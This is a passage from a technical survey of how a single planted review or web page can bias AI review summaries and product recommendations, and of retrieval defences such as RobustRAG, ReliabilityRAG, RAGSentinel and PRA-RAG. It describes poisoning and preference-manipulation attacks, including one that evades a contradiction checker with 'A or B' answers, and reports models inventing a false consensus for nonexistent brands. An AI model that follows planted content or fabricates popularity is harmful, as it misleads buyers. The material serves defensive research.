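Most of the experiments so far used questions with one right answer, such as the maximum penalty under a law. For a question like "Is this blender any good?", the nine honest owners disagree, and an agent could sum up their reviews fairly in several ways. The rival who wrote the tenth review therefore has more ways to influence the summary. That review can change which points the agent puts first, how much space they get, or how many owners seem to agree, even if every sentence in the answer has some support in the reviews.

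### Mention, share and recommendation

Suppose that, from the nine honest reviews alone, the agent would have written "Owners like its power, though some find it noisy. Worth buying." The planted review could affect this answer in three ways:

| Outcome | The agent's answer |
|---|---|
| The answer mentions the planted review | "Most owners like its power. One reports a smoking motor. Worth buying." |
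| The planted view gets more than its share | "Owners like its power but warn of overheating. Worth buying." |
| The recommendation changes | "Owners like its power, but a rival model is the better buy." |

The changed recommendation doesn't mention the motor at all, so a test that searches answers for planted phrases would miss it.

A simple measure of share compares the space a view gets with the number of people who hold it:

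over-representation = share of the summary's points / share of the reviews

In "owners like its power but warn of overheating", one of the two points about the blender comes from one of the ten reviews, so the ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The ratio is only a rough guide, because a short summary has too little room to represent every review in proportion, and a summary with a third of its length about the motor is still accurate if it makes clear that only one owner complained.

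### How review summarisers work

A review summariser may work in stages instead of giving a model all the text at once. Apple has published a description of the system that writes its App Store summaries. Software filters out reviews that contain spam, profanity or fraud. A language model then splits each remaining review into points with one topic and one sentiment each. Another model names the topic of each point, and software merges names that mean nearly the same thing. The system chooses topics mainly by popularity, with some allowance for balance, relevance, helpfulness and freshness. It picks representative points that fit the app's overall ratings, and a third model turns them into a paragraph of 100–300 characters.

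If this system summarized the blender reviews, its popularity rule would probably leave out the smoking motor, because only the planted review mentions it. But that review could still influence the summary at several stages. The filter may not catch it, since *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that people and language models can't tell machine-written fake reviews from real ones. If the review complains separately about smoke, a burning smell and a hot base, it produces three points. That makes overheating look like a common complaint if the software counts points instead of reviewers, and Apple doesn't say which it counts. The software might also merge the claim about the smoking motor with an honest remark that the base gets warm, and report both as overheating.

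A planted review can also gain influence when a product has thousands of reviews, because the summariser may read only a sample. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes one way to choose the sample. Software scores each review by how often it uses the main topic words of the whole collection, then accepts reviews from the highest score down. Quotas keep the mix of sentiments and topics close to that of the full set. A planted negative review full of common topic words would score well, and the quotas wouldn't exclude it because they reserve places for negative reviews. If the software cut 5,000 reviews to 50, the planted review's share of the reviews would rise from 0.02% to 2%.

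The usual quality checks wouldn't catch the problem either. Apple's human raters judged whether each summary faithfully represented the input reviews. The automatic check in *OpinioRAG* (2025) gives a full score when a summary's opinion directly matches any retrieved opinion with the same topic and sentiment. A sentence about the smoking motor would pass because it matches the planted review.

### Whether summaries match the reviews

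Most studies of model-written summaries find that the summaries give minority views too little space, which should limit the influence of a lone planted review. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about AI's effect on people's lives, and asked participants whether their view was a minority one. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

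*REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) tested five older models, including GPT-4o, on sets of eight Amazon reviews or 30 political tweets. Each set was split evenly between two sides or 75% to 25%. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, 55–58% of the summaries failed a test of whether they represented both sides fairly.

Asking the models to count the opinions on each side before writing raised the failure rate for four of the five models when used on its own. Combined with an instruction to think step by step, it lowered the rate by 3.7 points for GPT-4o mini but by less than a point for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

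None of these studies added one false review to a set of honest ones and measured how the summary's emphasis changed. In 2024, *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* described attacks on summarisers as largely unexplored, and a test with one planted review is still hard to find. The smallest minority in the Amazon sets was two reviews out of eight, and the reviewers weren't trying to get into a summary. The results suggest that a summariser would give too little weight to a single ordinary complaint, but they don't show how it would treat one written to stand out.

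*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) describes a way to check whether a summary gives some views too much or too little space. It treats each source statement as a voter who approves of the summary points closest to it in meaning. Each voter gets a budget to pay for those points, and budgets are higher for views that the summary over-represents. In one test on comments about a city, the two over-represented topics had average budgets of 0.27 and 0.29 under one payment rule, while the under-represented topic of infrastructure and transit had 0.12. A shop could use such an audit to notice that one complaint about a motor dominated a summary. The audit would depend on software matching statements correctly, and the researchers found some odd matches.

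### Choosing between products

There is more evidence on recommendations, partly because sellers have an obvious reason to influence them. Search engine optimisation is meant to raise a page's rank in search results, while generative engine optimisation (GEO) is meant to get the page's content featured in an AI system's answer. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced GEO in 2024 as a way to improve a page's visibility and did not study its use as an attack.

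In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) studied an attack they call preference manipulation. They published pages for invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose among these and real cameras from established brands. Text aimed at the model raised an invented camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%. The real cameras' rate could stay at 57.9% because Copilot could recommend several products at once. When two similar invented cameras competed, an attack promoting one lowered the other's recommendation rate.

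These pages ranked too low to appear in an ordinary search, so the researchers told Copilot to look at their site. Their attacks relied mostly on planted instructions. Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported the problem in March 2024.

Later experiments planted no instructions for the model. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) saved ten search results for each product question and replaced the most prominent real brand on some of the pages with an invented one. When they altered only the top page, the two most vulnerable of six open-weight models named the invented brand in 27% of answers. When they altered a page further down, the rate was 1–4%.

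Luo and Chen found a much larger effect of position than Dong and colleagues did. Luo and Chen ran their one-page test only on electronics, where models have good information about the real brands. When they altered the top three pages, the 12 models they tested named the invented brand in 23% of answers about phones and computers and 82% of answers about restaurants and other dining.

Of the 1,154 answers that named the invented brand in the three-page test, 99% recommended it and 57% listed it first. The test favoured the attacker, because the researchers gave the invented brand everything the page's author had written about a real one. When they instead added a promotional paragraph and left the rest of the page unchanged, the attack was weaker on average.

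Some answers also included a made-up consensus. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended a nonexistent brand of screen protector and described it as popular in online technical communities, although the altered pages contained no such claim. Answers that recommended an invented brand had 1.5 to 11 times as many phrases suggesting consensus as answers that didn't. A user who saw one of these answers couldn't tell that the model had made up the brand's popularity.

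In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) measured how much editing one page changed a business's rank. They saved the pages, about 14 per question, that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 found for questions such as the best restaurants in a city. They then edited one page to promote a real business, which in most cases hadn't been on the model's original list. An automated attacker had up to 20 tries per trial and saw the new ranking after each one.

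The business ranked first in 62 of 124 trials, but only 12 of those successes came on the first try. It never ranked first in 160 runs with unedited pages. Edits that had worked once worked again in 94% of fresh runs with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet. In one comparison, visible claims succeeded in 10 of 12 trials and visible instructions in 2 of 12. This fits the earlier finding that Claude Haiku 4.5 is less affected by instructions than by false claims.

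The 50% overall rate applies to an attacker who can keep rewriting a page while everything else stays the same. On a live service, the other sources change between searches, and the blender seller learns less from each attempt.

### How large the effect is

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three models a choice of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones, with identical ratings, prices and review counts. The models always chose the real brand. When one invented rival added false clinical evidence to its description, the real brand's share fell to 19.8%. The share recovered to 55.0% when three rivals made the same kind of claim and 93.8% when all nine did, so an unusual claim had more effect than one that every rival made.

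The products were tied, so even a small influence could produce the large fall from 100% to 19.8%. In head-to-head tests, an invented brand won half the time with a rating advantage of only 0.075 of a star. Chu and Hou estimate that the false evidence had about the same effect as a 0.17-star advantage. An effect of that size could decide between two evenly matched blenders but make little difference if one had a much better rating.

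A choice rate also can't distinguish between strong effects once they all approach 100%. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, avoid this by raising the price of the promoted product:

price-equivalent = the smallest price premium at which the product wins no more than half of the choices

When prices were equal, adding any one of six of the researchers' cues, such as a sentence calling the product a best-seller, got that product chosen at least 95% of the time. The weakest of the six offset a price difference of 1.6% and the strongest 21.4%, or $1.60 and $21.40 on a $100 blender. The researchers added these cues to sellers' own descriptions, so a similar sentence in a customer's review could be worth more or less.

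Recommendations on live services also vary without any attack. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) describes a study in which about half of the recommended brands changed when researchers asked several major AI services the same question twice.

### The invented wristband

On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV showed viewers how to get a nonexistent product into AI recommendations. An industry insider invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9 and used commercial GEO software to write articles about it. Readers can count the planted items in the programme's text, which Huanqiu published as *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*.

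The software first posted two articles. Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model about the Apollo-9 by name. The model described the wristband, repeated invented features such as "quantum entanglement sensing", and said it suited older people. It drew on only one of the articles. This was a data void, since no honest page about the Apollo-9 could exist.

Over three days, the insider posted 11 more articles about the wristband: eight "expert reviews", two industry rankings and one user review. When the insider then asked for smart health wristband recommendations, as someone who hadn't heard of the Apollo-9 might, two AI models included it and placed it near the top. One article had been enough to get the wristband described, but these recommendations came after 13. CCTV didn't test whether fewer would have worked or say how many AI models left the wristband out.

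Chinese state media call this "AI poisoning". China Media Project (2026) describes it as embedding hidden instructions, but the CCTV text mentions only promotional articles. In June, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) reported that the trade had continued and that the exposure had made more people aware of it. An advertising-association official told the paper that DeepSeek now treats self-published accounts without news credentials as high-risk sources. Such a rule could have stopped the wristband articles, which the insider posted on such accounts.

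In a later stunt that needed less material, a researcher got ChatGPT to recommend an invented deodorant over real products, according to Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026). It-daily's *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf* reports that the brand had only a three-page website and one Substack post, with no fake reviews. The site targeted people with sensitive skin and used specific ingredient terms, so it probably faced less competition than a page about deodorant in general.

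### Discussion threads

Comments in a thread respond to each other, so a planted comment can influence a summary in ways a product review can't, including through reply order. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) notes that language models don't attend equally to all parts of a long text, so a summary may under-represent speakers because of when they spoke. The same could happen to comments low in a thread. An adversary who replies early, or whose comment the site sorts to the top, might get more space in the summary with the same comment.

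Votes can raise a comment's position, and the agent may also see the score and treat it as a sign of agreement. The closest evidence is from Chu and Hou, who added claims of popularity to an invented brand's description. The invented brand then beat the known brand in 7% of trials with Claude Sonnet and 81% with Gemini 3 Flash, so the effect of a high score probably depends heavily on the model. Faking a high score would also take many accounts, since each can cast only one vote, whereas a single account can write a claim of popularity.

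Quotation makes one comment look like several. Suppose ten people comment on the blender, and the rival's comment about the smoking motor comes first. Four owners quote it and reply that theirs has never smoked. Half of the comments now mention a smoking motor, so a summariser that picks topics by popularity could make it the main subject. A careful summary would say that one person reported smoke and four disagreed, not that owners are divided over the motor. Researchers don't seem to have tested votes or quotation directly, but the repetition bias that Schuster and colleagues found suggests that quotation could matter.

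Threads also make it harder to measure how far a planted source moves the agent's conclusion. In a set of independent reviews, a researcher can delete the planted review and see what the agent concludes from the rest. Deleting a planted comment from a thread leaves the replies it prompted, such as the four about smoke, which are honest but whose subject was set by the adversary.

### Reporting counts instead of a verdict

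An agent could report how opinion divides and leave the decision to the user. For the blender, it might write "8 of 10 reviewers gave it at least three stars, and one reported a smoking motor." One planted review can completely reverse a yes-or-no verdict, but it can change a share of k reviews by at most 1 / k, because a share is an average of ones and zeros. Here the planted review lowers the share giving at least three stars from 8 of 9 (89%) to 8 of 10 (80%), which is within the limit of 10 percentage points.

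The limit holds only if something counts each reviewer once and counts correctly. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, take this job away from the model that writes the summary. A model first records each film critic's opinion of aspects such as plot and pacing. A fixed rule then looks for the overall description ω that disagrees least with the critics' recorded opinions K₁ to Kₙ:

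D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

Here d is the amount of disagreement with one critic, and f combines the amounts. If f adds them up, the best description follows the majority on each aspect, much like a median. Another model then puts the result into words. In the researchers' tests, some strong models, such as GPT-5, handled disagreement reasonably well without this step, but others did much worse.

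Separate counting is still vulnerable when few reviewers mention an aspect. If the planted review is the only one to discuss the blender's motor, its opinion is the majority on that aspect. The agent needs to report "1 of 10 reviewers", because "all reviewers who mentioned the motor" would make the rival's opinion look unanimous.

Counts also leave out how serious a complaint is. One report of a smoking motor may deserve more attention than five complaints about the colour, and a buyer may reasonably act on it alone. Readers can also mistake "8 of 10 reviewers" for 80% of owners, although people who write reviews may differ from those who don't.

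The wording of a count can also influence the choice. Buecheler and colleagues described one product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and an otherwise matching product with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Both sentences give the same return rate, but the wording difference had one of the largest price-equivalents in their tests. An agent that reports counts should therefore word them the same way for every product.

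Luo and Chen tried dropping poorly supported claims by allowing only brands that appeared in at least four of the ten pages. This rule excluded the invented brand in 90% of cases, but it also discarded 63% of legitimate recommendations on average. Reporting "1 of 10 pages recommends this brand" instead would keep the legitimate recommendations, but the user would still see the invented brand.

Someone who asks whether to buy a blender usually wants an answer, and a list of counts leaves them to spend time and effort working out part of it themselves. An agent that makes the purchase itself has to turn the counts into a yes or a no, and one planted review can still flip that decision when the blender is close to the cut-off.

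## Reading each source separately and combining the answers

When a model reads all ten blender reviews as one text, the planted one can change how it treats the other nine. An agent can prevent this by having the model answer from each source alone and then combining the answers by a fixed rule, a design called isolate-then-aggregate. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first version with a proof of robustness, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*.

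Software first splits the k retrieved passages into groups of consecutive search results, with one passage per group by default. The model answers the question once for each group, seeing only that group's text, and replies "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant. A fixed rule then combines the answers into one.

A planted passage can spoil only the answer from its own group, whether it contains a false claim or an instruction. A model that obeys the line "disregard the other reviews" does no further harm, because that call contains no other reviews.

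### When a vote is safe

The rule is simplest when the question has a fixed list of possible answers, such as "buy" and "don't buy". Each group casts one vote or abstains, and the answer with the most votes wins. Suppose the honest passages give a votes to the leading answer and b to the runner-up. The adversary controls k' votes and can do no better than give them all to the runner-up. The leading answer still wins if

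a > b + k', which is the same as a − b > k'

The winner is therefore safe if its lead among the honest answers exceeds the number of planted items. With k = 10 and k' = 1, nine answers are honest. If those split 5 to 3 with one abstention, the planted vote can only narrow the result to 5 to 4, so the result is certified. If they split 4 to 3 with two abstentions, the planted vote can force a tie, so there is no guarantee.

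For the blender, suppose the model votes "buy" after reading a review with four or five stars, "don't buy" after one or two stars, and abstains at three. The honest reviews produce seven votes to buy and one against, so even five planted reviews couldn't change the verdict, whereas a single one pushed the mean below the 3.8 cut-off. The vote is steadier partly because it measures only whether most owners are satisfied, which is easier to determine than how satisfied they are.

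As with the median, an agent can check its verdict without knowing which vote is planted, by taking one vote away from the winner and seeing whether it is still ahead. A 6–3 vote passes and a 5–4 vote fails. Passing means that one planted item didn't decide the verdict, though the verdict could still be wrong.

This certificate assumes that the planted passage is added to the list and pushes the lowest-ranked honest one off. An adversary who alters an honest passage does more damage, because the leading answer can lose a vote while the runner-up gains one. The lead, counted across all ten honest answers, must then exceed 2k'. The planted Reddit comments in the Cornell experiments were alterations of this kind, since they sat inside pages that the agents already retrieved. When Xiang and colleagues allowed one altered passage instead of one added one, the share of multiple-choice questions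 they could certify fell from 71% to 59%. For questions with short written answers, the share fell from 26–38% to 13–28%.

### Larger groups

When the model reads one passage at a time, it may miss meaning that depends on reading two together. RobustRAG can use larger groups, but then there are fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of three make four groups, and one planted passage can corrupt one of them. For the result to be safe, the winning answer must lead by more than one vote among the three unaffected groups, which means 3 to 0, or 2 to 0 with one abstention. Groups of five leave only one unaffected group, so no result is safe, and a single group of ten is the same as ordinary RAG.

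In one test on news questions, RobustRAG was seven percentage points less accurate than ordinary RAG without an attack when it read passages one at a time. Reading them in groups of three removed that loss but lowered the share of answers that the researchers could certify.

Larger groups also complicate the proof. A passage planted at the top of the list moves every later passage down one place and so changes which honest passages share a group. Xiang and colleagues therefore check every position the planted passage could take and keep the worst result.

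### Counting keywords

Voting works poorly on free text, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Everest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG counts keywords instead. Software extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one, so repeating a word within an answer doesn't raise its count. The words and phrases whose counts reach a threshold go back to the model in alphabetical order, and the model writes the final answer from them without seeing any passages.

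The threshold is

μ = min(α × n, β)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and the developer sets α and β. With α = 0.3, β = 3 and ten answers, a word needs a count of three.

Suppose the question is what owners complain about, and all nine honest reviews yield an answer. The planted review can add one to the count of any word it chooses:

| Word | Honest answers containing it | Count after the attack | Outcome |
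|---|---|---|---|
| noise | 4 | 4 or 5 | Always kept |
| leak | 2 | 2 or 3 | Contestable |
| lid | 1 | 1 or 2 | Never kept |
| smoke | 0 | 0 or 1 | Never kept |

The rival can't get the smoking motor into the answer, but it could push the leak, a real minority complaint, past the threshold by complaining about it too. In general, a word is contestable if its honest count is below μ but no lower than μ − k'.

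To certify an answer, the researchers run the model on every possible combination of contestable words, along with the words that are certain to stay, and record the worst result. They repeat this for the case where the model answers "I don't know" from the planted passage, since that changes n and can change the threshold. The number of combinations doubles with each contestable word, so if there are more than 15, they stop and count the question as having no guarantee.

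### Combining answers token by token

Keywords lose too much information for a paragraph-length answer. RobustRAG can instead combine the groups' predictions while the model writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. Software adds up these probabilities across the groups. If the highest total exceeds the second-highest by more than a margin η, the software picks the top token. Otherwise it picks the token the model would write from memory, without any passages. Every group then continues from the same partial answer.

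Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so k' planted passages can change the gap A − B by at most k'. For some biographies the researchers set η = 4. With one planted passage, the outcome depends on the gap among the honest passages:

| Honest gap | Next token |
|---|---|
| Above 5 | Always the honest passages' top choice |
| Above 3, up to 5 | That choice or the one from memory |
| 3 or less | Always the one from memory |

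The adversary can sometimes choose between two harmless tokens but can never insert one of its own. The drawback is that the model writes more of the answer from memory, which helps little when the question is about a blender released last month. For short answers the researchers set η = 0, so the honest gap must exceed 1 at every token, as in the vote.

This method needs the model's token probabilities. Xiang and colleagues didn't use it with GPT-3.5, because OpenAI's interface would have required a separate call for every token.

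### The guarantee and the results

All three rules give a guarantee of the same form. Let M be a score that compares an answer with a reference answer a. RobustRAG has τ-robustness on a question if

M(r', a) ≥ τ for every answer r' that an adversary with k' planted passages can cause

The adversary may know the whole system, including the model's weights and the user's question. It may write anything in the planted passages and place them anywhere in the list. For questions with a right answer, M is 1 or 0, so a certified accuracy of 70% means that for 70% of the questions, no adversary within the limit could make the agent answer wrongly.

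The researchers tested two open-weight models from 2023, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, with ten passages from Google Search, one of them planted. The ranges cover both models and the different combining rules:

| Task | RobustRAG with no attack | Certified with one planted passage |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, news | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Short answers, news | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Short answers, Google queries | 53–62% | 26–36% |
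| Biographies, score out of 100 | 62–71 | 39–51 |

Ordinary RAG has a certified accuracy of zero. Without an attack, it did about as well as RobustRAG on most of the question sets. On the short news questions with Mistral, for example, it scored 69%, and RobustRAG's keyword version scored 71%. Ordinary RAG did better than RobustRAG on biographies, scoring 78.4 out of 100 with Mistral and 71.8 with Llama. With GPT-3.5, also a 2023 model in this test, RobustRAG had similar certified accuracy on questions but scored only 24 on biographies.

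The multiple-choice format nearly doubled the share of news questions that the researchers could certify, partly because the choices include the right answer, which makes the questions easier. Fixed choices also stop honest votes from splitting over wording. An agent can use them to decide whether to buy a blender, but not to describe what owners think of it.

Each question set had only 100 questions, and the biography set had 50. A figure of 38% from 100 questions has a margin of error of nearly ten points when applied to other questions of the same kind. The certified share could also differ for current models. They probably extract the right answer more often from passages that contain it, which would widen the right answer's lead, but they still couldn't extract it from passages that don't.

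Xiang and colleagues also ran real attacks, repeating the malicious text ten times within one passage for the question sets. On short-answer questions, planted instructions made ordinary RAG give the attacker's answer 66–97% of the time, and planted false claims did so 37–80% of the time. Neither attack succeeded more than 15% of the time against RobustRAG. With Mistral and keyword counting, accuracy on the news questions was 72% under attack, but the researchers could certify an accuracy of only 38%. So on roughly a third of the questions, the answer was correct under these two attacks but might not be under a stronger one.

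RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Ten calls take less than ten times as long as one because each is much shorter and they can run at the same time.

### Filtering documents before the final answer

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each document, but uses these answers only to decide which documents to trust. A smaller language model checks every pair of answers for a contradiction. Software then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie. The main model reads those documents together and writes the final answer, which loses much less detail than combining the separate answers.

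They tested this with GPT-4o mini and one planted instruction among ten documents, placed either first or last. The attacked columns give the lower of the two results:

| Defence | Google queries, no attack | Attacked | Biographies, no attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 61.2 | 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 80.1 | 77.9 |

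The drawback is that any planted document the filter misses regains its full influence, because the model then reads it alongside the honest ones. RobustRAG's final step never includes planted text, except for keywords that also appear in honest answers.

The proof is also weaker, giving only a high probability that no planted document gets through, provided that at most a fifth of the documents are planted, the list is long enough and the contradiction checker makes few mistakes. With nine honest documents, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than about 5.6% of the time. This limit falls as the list grows, to about 0.5% for 100 honest documents. Shen and colleagues used a checker that is about 91% accurate on a standard test, so it is unclear whether their checker meets either limit. The proof also assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent,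 but one oddly worded honest review could seem to contradict several others.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) filters the documents before the main model reads them, instead of combining separate answers. A second, smaller model reads the question with each document in turn, and software records how the document shifts that model's internal state. Documents whose shifts lie far from the geometric median count as outliers. The main model then reads up to half of the documents, chosen from those closest to the median.

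Quan and colleagues prove that the filter removes every planted document if honest documents are in the majority, cluster tightly and lie far enough from the planted ones. The software subtracts the average shift before it compares documents, so the ten remaining vectors add up to zero. If one document is planted, the average of the nine honest vectors is one-ninth as long as the planted vector and points the other way. The proof requires that average to be more than 1.25 times as long as the distance between the two most different honest documents, so the planted document must lie more than 12.5 times that distance from the honest average. Nine owners' reviews would rarely be similar enough to meet this condition. Quan and colleagues report good experimental results, with attack success rates of at most 11% in their main tests, but the theorem does little to explain them.

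### A limit on meaning instead of answers

*PRA-RAG* (current version July 2026) applies its guarantee to the embedding that summarises the retrieved texts. By default it retrieves eight texts and forms every possible group of three, giving 56 overlapping groups. The researchers set the planted share at 20%, or 1.6 of the eight texts, which they round down to one.

One planted text appears in 21 of the 56 groups and leaves 35 clean, a majority of 62.5%. Two planted texts would leave 20 clean groups, or 36%. The method therefore tolerates one planted text out of eight, while a simple majority vote among the texts would tolerate three. Overlapping groups make the trade-off over group size steeper, because each planted text enters many groups instead of one.

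The software chooses the most central group and averages the embeddings of that group's three texts, giving more weight to texts closer to the question. An open-weight model takes this average as input instead of the texts. For closed models such as GPT-5-mini, another model first turns the average into words.

Planted texts can move the chosen centre by at most 2R, where R is the radius of a ball that would still hold more than half of the groups after any permitted attack. Finding the exact centre takes too long, so the researchers use an approximate centre and a limit of three times an estimated radius. They measure distance as an angle, and their average limits under attack range from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have no similarity by this measure, so many of these limits permit almost any change of meaning. A limit on the angle also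 doesn't show whether the final answer is right.

According to the description of the attacker, the method doesn't need honest and planted texts to be clearly separable. But the analysis in an appendix assumes that groups containing a planted text lie outside the region where most clean groups cluster. Without such a gap, according to the appendix, no geometric method could guarantee a clean choice.

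This defence did much better in tests than these limits suggest. With Mistral-7B, attacks in the style of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 1–3% of questions, compared with 9–24% for RobustRAG in the same tests. With GPT-5-mini, four kinds of attack succeeded on 0–9%. But a model can still give many wrong answers when few attacks succeed. On HotpotQA, whose questions each draw on more than one document, Mistral-7B answered 37% of attacked questions correctly with this defence and 56% with RobustRAG.

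In another test, four of 20 texts were planted, so only 49% of the possible groups of three contained no planted text. Even so, attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. The guarantee can't explain that result because it requires a majority of groups to be free of planted texts. The planted texts were probably easy to distinguish from the honest ones in the embedding, and a rival who imitated honest reviews more closely might succeed more often.

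*PRA-RAG* averaged about six seconds per question with eight texts, compared with about 27 for RobustRAG on the same machines. With 16 texts there are 560 groups, and PRA-RAG's time rose to 65–72 seconds. Limiting it to a random sample of 200 groups reduced the time to about 12 seconds.

### Attacks designed around a defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against an adversary who has studied it. This isn't a concern for the questions that RobustRAG certifies, because the proof covers every possible planted text. On the remaining questions, which have no such proof, an adversary could guess which words are contestable and write a passage that pushes the most harmful combination past the threshold.

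*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports attack success rates of 73–80% against RobustRAG, far above the 15% maximum in the original tests. It also reports 76% for an attacker who tries to evade a competing defence. Its experiments vary the proportion of planted passages and include lists with ten planted passages for every honest one. If the high rates come from lists with a planted majority, they don't contradict the certificate, which gives no guarantee for such lists.

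Shen and colleagues designed an attack on their own contradiction checker. If the right answer is A and the attacker wants B, the planted document makes the model answer "A or B", which the checker rarely treats as contradicting A. They tried it on a version of their defence for long lists, which draws random pairs from 50 documents and favours higher-ranked ones. When the planted document ranked first, it got through the filter on 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for an ordinary planted instruction. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose A when it read "A or B" next to honest documents.

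This attack fails because the attacker has to concede the right answer. The blender seller has an easier task, since "powerful, but the motor smokes" doesn't contradict honest reviews that praise the power and don't mention the motor. If the user asks what owners say about the blender, a contradiction checker may find no conflict that would exclude the planted review. If the user asks whether to buy it, the answers from the separate reviews do conflict, and the checker can detect that.

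The ordinary attack's 61.4% is a concern in itself. The attack succeeded on only 12.3% of questions when the planted document ranked 25th, and on 0.8% when it ranked 50th. Weighting documents by search rank helps against planted pages that rank low, but hurts when the adversary's page reaches the top.

Quan and colleagues tried three attacks that each target one part of their filter. The highest success rate among their examples is 11%, on HotpotQA, up from 8%. But these attackers couldn't query the smaller model that examines the documents. That model is BGE-M3 by default, which anyone can download, so a determined attacker could guess the choice and test drafts against it. The researchers call direct access to this model an open problem. The main results in *PRA-RAG* come from four earlier attacks, so they don't show how the method would fare against an attack written to imitate the central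 group.

### Questions that need several sources

Reading sources separately works badly when no single source contains the answer. In the supplier task from *DRNOISE*, for example, a model that reads only a safety certificate or only a delivery record should answer "I don't know". If all the honest groups abstain in this way, one planted review that names a supplier wins the vote 1 to 0.

HotpotQA shows the cost. Quan and colleagues reran RobustRAG on newer small models with ten documents. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with one PoisonedRAG document in the attacked runs:

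| | Google queries | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no defence or attack | 78% | 76% | 86% |
| Accuracy, RobustRAG, no attack | 67% | 55% | 79% |
| Attack success, no defence | 38% | 51% | 32% |
| Attack success, RobustRAG | 6% | 23% | 6% |

RobustRAG lost 21 points of accuracy on HotpotQA, and attacks succeeded there about four times as often as on the other two datasets. Abstentions would explain both, since they remove honest votes and shrink the lead the planted document has to overcome. In the same tests, RobustRAG took five to seven times as long to run as ordinary RAG, well above the original estimate.

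Larger groups would help only if the passages that belong together happened to rank next to each other. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting the question instead, so that the agent would first ask which suppliers had a valid certificate and then which of them delivered on time. But most of the documents that answer each smaller question would have to be genuine. Often only one document records a delivery, so one planted document that contradicts it is enough to create a tie.

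### Thin coverage and split opinion

As with dilution, honest sources help only if they address the question. Suppose a user asks whether the blender's motor overheats. If eight honest reviews don't mention the motor and one says it stays cool, a planted review ties the vote at 1–1, even though honest reviews outnumber it nine to one. In a data void, where no honest source addresses the question, one planted source is enough to decide the answer. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone unless the useful ones outnumber the planted ones. In their multiple-choice test, certified accuracy stayed above 50% when three of the ten passages were planted, but it is necessarily zero when five are.

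All of these certificates also take the number of planted items as given, and someone who posts reviews under several names can exceed it.

When honest sources disagree, there may be no majority large enough to withstand a planted source. If five owners love the blender and four hate it, a single planted negative review can produce a tie. The agent can at least see that the margin is small and report a split instead of a verdict. ReliabilityRAG would instead keep the largest group of owners who agree and discard the others before the model writes anything. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a consistent majority, and suggest that a later version could look for several large groups and summarise each.

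A similar loss affects summaries of reviews. With a threshold of three, keyword counting drops the leak reported by two owners, along with the planted claim about smoke. If the tenth review had come from an honest owner whose motor smoked, the rule would have dropped that warning too.

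## Telling a planted outlier from a lone source that is right

Suppose an agent finds ten pages about the blender's safety. Nine are old and describe it as safe. The tenth, which a government safety agency published yesterday, announces a recall because the motor can catch fire. If the agent reads each page separately and takes a vote, "safe" wins 9 to 1. The result even qualifies for a certificate, because no single page could overturn that lead.

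A rival could also have written the tenth page and invented the recall. The agent would then see the same ten answers, so any rule T that uses only the answers must return the same verdict:

T(9 safe, 1 true recall) = T(9 safe, 1 false recall)

A rule that always ignores a lone false recall therefore also ignores a lone true one. The same problem arises with corrections and first reports of an event. To tell a false claim from a true one, the agent needs to know something besides the answers, such as who published each page or whether it can check the claim.

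The two mistakes also have different costs. Let c be the cost of heeding a false recall, L the cost of ignoring a true one, and p the chance that the recall is true. Heeding it is the better choice if

p > c / (c + L)

If L is 99 times c, the agent should act on any recall report with more than a 1% chance of being true. But a rival could easily invent a report that plausible, so an agent that followed this rule would often reject good blenders.

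### How models treat a correct minority

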